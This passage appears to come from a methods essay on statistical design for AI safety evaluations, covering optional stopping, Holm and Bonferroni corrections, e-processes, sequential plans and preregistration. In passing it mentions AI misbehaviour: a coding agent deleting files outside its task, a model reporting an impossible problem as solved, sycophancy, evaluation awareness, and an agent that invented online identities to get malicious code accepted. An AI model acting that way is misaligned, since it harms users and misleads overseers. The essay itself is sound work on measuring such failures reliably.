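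*AV-AIVAT* (2026) measured how often stopping an evaluation the first time the results look favourable leads to a false claim. It took results from poker-playing agents, shifted them so that the true effect was exactly zero, and simulated 2,000 leaderboard entries that each stopped this way. Of these entries, 61% claimed an effect, and half of those claims came within 59 hands.

This can happen without anyone intending it. An evaluator who has seen 5 failures in 200 runs and has some budget left will naturally want to do 50 more runs to be sure, but probably wouldn't if there had been only 2 failures.

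### Testing many behaviours

Suppose the evaluator tests 50 behaviours with 50 runs each, and the expected number of failures for each behaviour is 0.5. The two-standard-deviation rule then flags any behaviour with 2 or more failures, which gives a false-alarm rate of 9%. The evaluation would produce about 4.5 false alarms on average, compared with 1.1 if the counts followed a normal curve. The chance of no false alarms is about 1%.

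The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. With 50 tests and an α of 5%, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is 0.001 or less. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Here, a significant result requires at least 5 failures in 50 runs. With that threshold, the test detects a behaviour with a true rate of 10% only 57% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% less than 2% of the time.

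Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same guarantee but has more statistical power. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with α/(m−1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For example, an evaluator might test four behaviours with 200 runs each and get counts of 7, 6, 5 and 2.

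| Failures | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant under Holm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.0043 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.0160 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.052 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | No, stop here |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.0125 | – | No |

To see why the guarantee still holds, suppose three of the four behaviours are really at baseline. Holm's method can have flagged only the fourth behaviour before it first flags one of these three, so the threshold at that point is at most α/3. The chance that any of the three has a p-value that small is at most α.

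R. E. Tarone's 1990 method uses the fact that counts are whole numbers. Some tests have too few failures to reach significance, however those failures are split between the models. These tests cannot produce false alarms, so the correction can leave them out. When two models have the same number of runs, the smallest possible two-tailed p-value for a behaviour with t failures in total is about 2 × (1/2)^t. Tarone finds the smallest whole number K such that no more than K tests could reach α/K, then applies the threshold α/K to those tests.

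If 44 of the 50 behaviours have seven or fewer failures across the two models combined, and the other six have eight or more, then K is 6 and the threshold is 0.0083 instead of 0.001. A split of 8 failures to none is then significant, whereas under Bonferroni it would take 11 to none. The method doesn't help when testing for a rise above a fixed baseline, because a result in which every run fails would always be significant.

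All of these methods need a list of the tests they cover, called the family, and the choice of family can determine whether a result is significant. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of flaws in a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), applies Holm's method to three families. One result, with a p-value of 0.0059, is significant in a family limited to the paper's main claims but not in a family of every comparison in the paper. The paper adopts the narrower family and reports all three. That is the right way to report it, but readers would trust the choice of family more if the paper said when it was made.

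*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tests whether models refuse requests differently when cues suggest an evaluation. It groups its tests into families of 24, one test for each combination of four models and six languages, and puts harmful and harmless prompts in separate families. It applies Holm's method within each family, which limits the chance of any false positive in that family to at most 5%. The chance across two families can still be nearly 10%.

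An evaluator screening hundreds of behaviours may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged behaviours that are false alarms. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) takes this approach. It is better suited to searching for leads, where one false lead in twenty does little harm, than to deciding whether to release a model.

### Checking early without extra false alarms

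Clinical trials often need interim checks, because continuing a trial after the answer is clear can harm patients. Group-sequential plans allow a fixed number of checks and set a cut-off for each so that the total false-alarm rate stays below α. Stuart Pocock's 1977 plan is equally strict at every check. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 plan is very strict at the early checks, which leaves the final test almost as lenient as it would be without interim checks.

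An evaluator can calculate suitable cut-offs for a failure count directly. One plan for the running example stops with an alarm at 3 failures by run 50, 4 by run 100, 5 by run 150 or 6 by run 200. These happen to be the ordinary 5% cut-offs at each of those sizes, and the plan's overall false-alarm rate is 3.9%. A single exact test at 200 runs has a false-alarm rate of only 1.6%, which leaves enough room under the 5% limit for the three earlier checks.

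An e-process lets the evaluator check the results after every run, without a fixed schedule. It is a running score that starts at 1, never goes negative and has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, no matter when the evaluator stops. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a gambler's wealth. A gambler who starts with one unit and makes only fair or unfavorable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. The evaluator therefore rejects the null hypothesis when the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%.

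The simplest bet compares the baseline with one chosen alternative. With a baseline failure rate of 1% and an alternative of 3%, each failure multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each clean run multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. At the baseline rate the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.97/0.99 = 1, so the bet is fair. After 5 failures in 200 runs the score is 4.5, well below the threshold of 20.

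| Design, up to 200 runs | Failures that raise the alarm | False-alarm rate at 1% | Power at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 6 by run 200 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Four planned checks | 3 by run 50, 4 by 100, 5 by 150, 6 by 200 | 3.9% | 63% |
| E-process, checked after every run | 3 by run 17, 4 by 72, 5 by 127, 6 by 182, 7 by 200 | 1.8% | 52% |

The four-check plan also saves runs, since it stops after 145 on average if the true rate is 3%. The e-process is a little less powerful at 200 runs, but the evaluator can continue to 300 or 3,000 runs and the total chance of a false alarm never exceeds 5%. The evaluator with 5 failures and money for fifty more runs can therefore add them without invalidating the test, provided the plan named the e-process at the start.

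In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) build an anytime-valid test from an ordinary one. After each run, the evaluator calculates how likely the planned final test is to reject if the remaining runs follow the null hypothesis. In the running example, that probability starts at 1.6%. If failures occur at the baseline rate, its expected value never changes, so by the gambler's argument it has less than a 5% chance of ever reaching one third. A fifth failure by run 159 would bring it to that threshold and end the evaluation.

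### Stopping rules for other questions

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask when a developer has tested enough to have seen most kinds of failure. They target the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure not seen in any earlier run. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If six kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 500 runs, the estimate is 1.2%.

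That estimate doesn't account for a developer who keeps checking it and stops when it looks good. Li, Hays and colleagues therefore place a bet against each candidate value u of the probability. Each run multiplies the bet's score by 1 + λ(u − x), where x is 1 if the run shows a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. With u = 1% and λ = 1, every run without a new kind of failure multiplies the score by 1.01, so 302 such runs in a row take it past 20 and rule out 1%. One new kind of failure would cut the score to a hundredth of its value. The full method averages over bets of all sizes and many starting points, which makes it slower in the best case but lets the score recover from new kinds of failure found early. The developer can stop whenever the upper bound falls below a chosen limit.

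The UK AI Security Institute's optstop tool, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), is instead designed to stop sampling once an estimate is precise enough. It stops when a Bayesian interval for the success rate becomes narrower than a chosen width, or when more data barely narrows it. In tests on nine combinations of score type and performance level, it cut 57% to 97% of roughly 2,000 planned trials and changed the average score by less than one percentage point.

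Those tests used a width of 5 percentage points, which is reasonable for a benchmark score but too wide to be useful for a 1% failure rate. As a safeguard for rare events, Pilditch's tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit whenever estimated performance falls below 1%. With a simple uniform prior in place of the tool's own model, 68 runs without a failure would satisfy the ordinary rule and 348 would satisfy the stricter one. The nine tests never triggered the safeguard because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch reports checking the safeguard separately.

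The safeguard works only for scores near zero, so a safety evaluator has to score failures as 1. If 1 means "behaved well", a model with a 1% failure rate scores 99% and gets no extra runs. AISI's *Early Stopping*, which documents this feature of its evaluation software, similarly suggests skipping a prompt's remaining repeats after consistent results. That suits capability tests, but it can miss rare failures in safety tests, because a prompt that provokes a failure one time in ten gives five clean answers in a row 59% of the time.

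The tool also does not guarantee a false-alarm rate. Pilditch cites the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior, whatever the reason for stopping. This is defensible as a claim about what to believe, but in a simulation of the model for yes-or-no scores, the nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. An evaluator who needs a stated error rate should therefore use an e-process or a group-sequential plan.

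### Choosing the threshold from the costs

The regulator in Kaur's example, who thinks an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, is applying a general rule for setting a threshold from the costs. Let L be the loss ratio, the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds before testing that the model is unsafe. The result of the evaluation multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, the probability of the result for an unsafe model divided by its probability for a safe one. Releasing the model costs less on average than delaying it when

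likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × O).

Kaur applies the rule to evaluations with no failures, but the same inequality works for any number of failures. Suppose nine models in ten fail on 1% of runs and one in ten fails on 3%, so O is 1/9. For 200 runs, the likelihood ratio is 0.48 after 3 failures, 1.5 after 4, 4.5 after 5 and 13.9 after 6.

| Loss ratio, L | Delay release at | False-alarm rate | Share of 3% models missed |
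|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 failures | 1.6% | 44% |
| 10 | 4 failures | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 2 failures | 60% | 1.6% |

The conventional cut-off of 6 is best only if releasing a bad model does between about 0.65 and 2 times as much harm as a needless delay. Few people would say that about sabotage, but an evaluator who uses the 5% threshold out of habit implicitly assumes it.

With a loss ratio of 100, the rule delays more than half of the good models, which no developer would accept for long. It is better to do more runs. About 525 runs, with an alarm at 10 failures, keep both error rates below 5%. The prior odds are harder to settle, and a developer has a motive to set them low, but writing them down at least lets others object.

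### Choosing the number of runs

An evaluator usually picks a difference worth detecting, such as a tripled failure rate, and then looks for the smallest number of runs that gives an 80% chance of detecting it. With an exact test, however, adding runs can reduce power.

| Runs | Failures needed at the 5% level | Actual false-alarm rate | Power at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 5 | 5.0% | 71% |
| 199 | 6 | 1.6% | 55% |
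| 262 | 6 | 5.0% | 80% |
| 263 | 7 | 1.8% | 68% |

While the cut-off stays the same, each extra run adds a chance of another failure, so power and the false-alarm rate both rise. When the false-alarm rate would pass 5%, the cut-off has to go up by one failure, and power and the false-alarm rate both drop. The running example uses 200 runs, which is about the worst choice because it comes just after a drop.

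The normal-theory formulas in most sample-size calculators give a smooth curve without these steps. An evaluator should compute exact power for every feasible number of runs and choose one just before a drop. If the final number is uncertain, perhaps because some runs will crash, about 340 runs is safer, since power stays above 80% from there on.

### A plan for the running example

A complete plan for testing whether a coding agent deletes files outside its task might read as follows.

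| Item | What the evaluator writes down |
|---|---|
| Unit | One attempt at one task. A run with several deletions counts once. 262 independently written prompts, one run each. |
| Set-up | Model version, prompt template, sampling settings, tools and time limit, all frozen. |
| Baseline | 1%, a fixed requirement and not an estimate from an earlier model. |
| Direction | Upper tail only. |
| Test and level | Exact binomial test at 5%. Six or more failures delay the release. |
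| Power | 80% against a true rate of 3%. |
| Stopping | No test before run 262. If somebody halts the evaluation for safety, the report gives the count and no p-value. |
| Exclusions | Replace a run only if the environment crashed before the agent's first action. Refusals and time-outs stay in as non-failures. No verdict if more than 5% of runs time out. |
| Grader checks | Before the runs, the grader must catch all 30 planted deletions. People read every flagged run, and only confirmed failures count. |
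| Report | Count, runs, p-value and 95% upper bound, whatever the result. Any other analysis carries the label "exploratory". |

Each entry prevents one way of changing the verdict later. For example, discarding one failing run as malformed turns 6 failures into 5. The set-up matters as much. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested three small open models and found that, on every benchmark they tried, changing only the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples or the scoring method could reverse which of two models scored higher. On one benchmark, such changes could produce all six possible rankings of the three models.

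The clause about independent prompts is needed because a large number of runs can be generated from only a few distinct prompts. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a test set of 17,942 rows generated from nine distinct sentences. The project's release check counts distinct sentences, so it returned no verdict on that set.

The grader may still miss some failures, which would reduce the test's power. Catching all 30 planted deletions shows, with 95% confidence, that its sensitivity is at least 90%. If sensitivity is exactly 90%, a model that fails 3% of the time produces confirmed failures 2.7% of the time, and power falls from 80% to 71%. The plan still compares confirmed failures with the full 1%, which keeps false alarms below 5% but makes the test slightly too lenient towards the model.

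Under this plan, 5 failures after 200 runs would not yet have supported a conclusion. The remaining 62 runs produce at least one more failure 46% of the time if the true failure rate is 1%, and 85% of the time if it is 3%.

### What published studies fix in advance

Plans this complete are rare in safety reports. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. Without those numbers, a reader can't repeat the significance test or check whether the developer chose it beforehand.

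Some academic work comes closer to fixing the test in advance. Yang and Wang's *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) labels each group of tests as confirmatory or exploratory. The paper applies Holm's correction to six confirmatory comparisons between models. These comparisons use only the 21 pairs of problems that the researchers added to an original nine. Comparisons that pool all 30 pairs are exploratory, as are the tests of warnings to the model.

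In their later study, the source of the steel-beam problems, Yang and Wang fixed 28 of the 40 paired comparisons before the main runs, and they report the correction both ways. They add that later stages drew on earlier results and that "this is not preregistration". They had also required 85% agreement between two methods of classifying the models' replies. On one class, the methods agreed on 32 out of 38 replies, or 84%, and they report that the check fell short. Without a written criterion, researchers might easily call 84% good agreement.

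Registered plans also go wrong in execution. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) registered a Holm correction, but its analysis code left it out. The paper reports the omission and applies the correction afterwards, which changes no verdict. Running the analysis code on invented data before the evaluation would have exposed the omission. *IatroBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, includes a table of its registered tests next to the tests it ran. The table shows that one kind of scoring covered only 245 of 3,600 responses in the main run and that one planned check was not run.

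*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) barred its researchers from stopping early for significance or repeating a valid result. After the run for one experimental condition broke four times, they wrote down that the fifth attempt would be the last. It also failed, so they recorded the result as missing.

Plans rarely record the development work that preceded them. An evaluator may have tried fifteen prompts before choosing the one in the plan, but the significance test accounts for only that one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template that asks how many versions the researcher tried and on which models. It doesn't treat trying several versions as misconduct, since most experiments need some development, but readers need to know the number. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to publicly record their thresholds, decision rules and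 expected result before the run.

### Can an audit explore and still be valid?

Many evaluators will object that their job is to find failures nobody thought of. At AISI, for example, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code accepted. It is hard to imagine a plan that listed this behavior, and an auditor who follows a fixed script will miss things like it.

One confirmed case is enough to show that a failure can happen, without a significance test. A test becomes necessary when the evaluator wants to say how often the failure happens, or that it happens more often than some baseline.

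The evaluator can explore first and then confirm on new runs. Suppose the evaluator tests the 50 behaviours with 50 runs each, then makes 200 fresh runs on every behaviour with at least 2 failures. The evaluator flags a behaviour only if at least 6 of its fresh runs fail, ignoring the original runs. If all 50 behaviours are at baseline, the expected number of false alarms drops from 4.5 to 0.07, for about 900 extra runs. A behaviour with a true failure rate of 3% passes both cut-offs 25% of the time. That detection rate is poor, but the Bonferroni correction on the original runs detects the same behaviour less than 2% of the time.

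*Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of safety instructions in 16 languages, planned 480 runs for a largely exploratory first stage, then publicly registered its hypotheses before a second stage of 720. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* uses an automated search that records the type of test, the direction and the baseline before testing a suspected behaviour, and reuses that record unchanged in every later round.

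Zhou and colleagues go further by letting the auditor choose each case based on earlier results. Their null hypothesis is that the model performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs. If "acceptably" means failing at most 5% of the time, and the auditor bets on finding a group where the model fails half the time, each failure multiplies the score by 10 and each success multiplies it by about 0.53. Two failures in four cases bring the score to 28, which rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level regardless of how the auditor picked the cases or when they stopped.

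One drawback of this freedom is that cases an auditor picked for their difficulty can't be used to estimate the average failure rate. Another is that finding no problems shows the model is sound only to the extent that this auditor would have found a problem if there were one. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the model in general only if the auditor's search is guaranteed to find a weak group eventually.

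### Thresholds or estimates

A more basic objection is that evaluators should not use significance thresholds at all. The American Statistical Association said in 2016 that decisions should not rest only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. In March 2019, Ronald Wasserstein, Allen Schirm and Nicole Lazar argued in the association's journal for dropping the phrase "statistically significant". The same month, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane made a similar case in *Nature*, with more than 800 signatories.

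If one model fails six times in 200 runs and another fails five times, only the first result is significant, but the 95% intervals for their failure rates are nearly the same (1.1% to 6.4% and 0.8% to 5.7%). A report that gave only whether each result was significant would make the models look more different than the intervals suggest.

In 2018, Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the significance threshold to 0.005 for new discoveries. Daniël Lakens and colleagues replied that researchers should justify a level for each study, which is close to what Kaur's rule does. For a safety evaluation, 0.005 would move the threshold in the wrong direction, because it requires at least 7 failures in 200 runs to reach significance and misses a tripled failure rate 61% of the time.

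John Ioannidis defended thresholds in 2019, arguing that without a rule fixed in advance, people will read almost any result as support for what they already think. This seems the strongest consideration for safety evaluations, because the organisation that runs the test often wants to release the model. It must either release the model or not, so if no threshold exists beforehand, somebody will in effect choose one after seeing the count. Reporting an interval instead of a p-value doesn't prevent that, and optional stopping damages intervals just as badly. The false claims in *AV-AIVAT* came from ordinary confidence intervals that excluded zero when the test stopped.

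An evaluator can satisfy most of both camps with a non-inferiority test, because its threshold can be set on an estimate. For example, the developer may release the model only if the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below 3%, which allows up to 3 failures in 262 runs. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass 73% of such evaluations, and one that fails 3% of the time would pass 4%. The published bound also shows how close the decision was.
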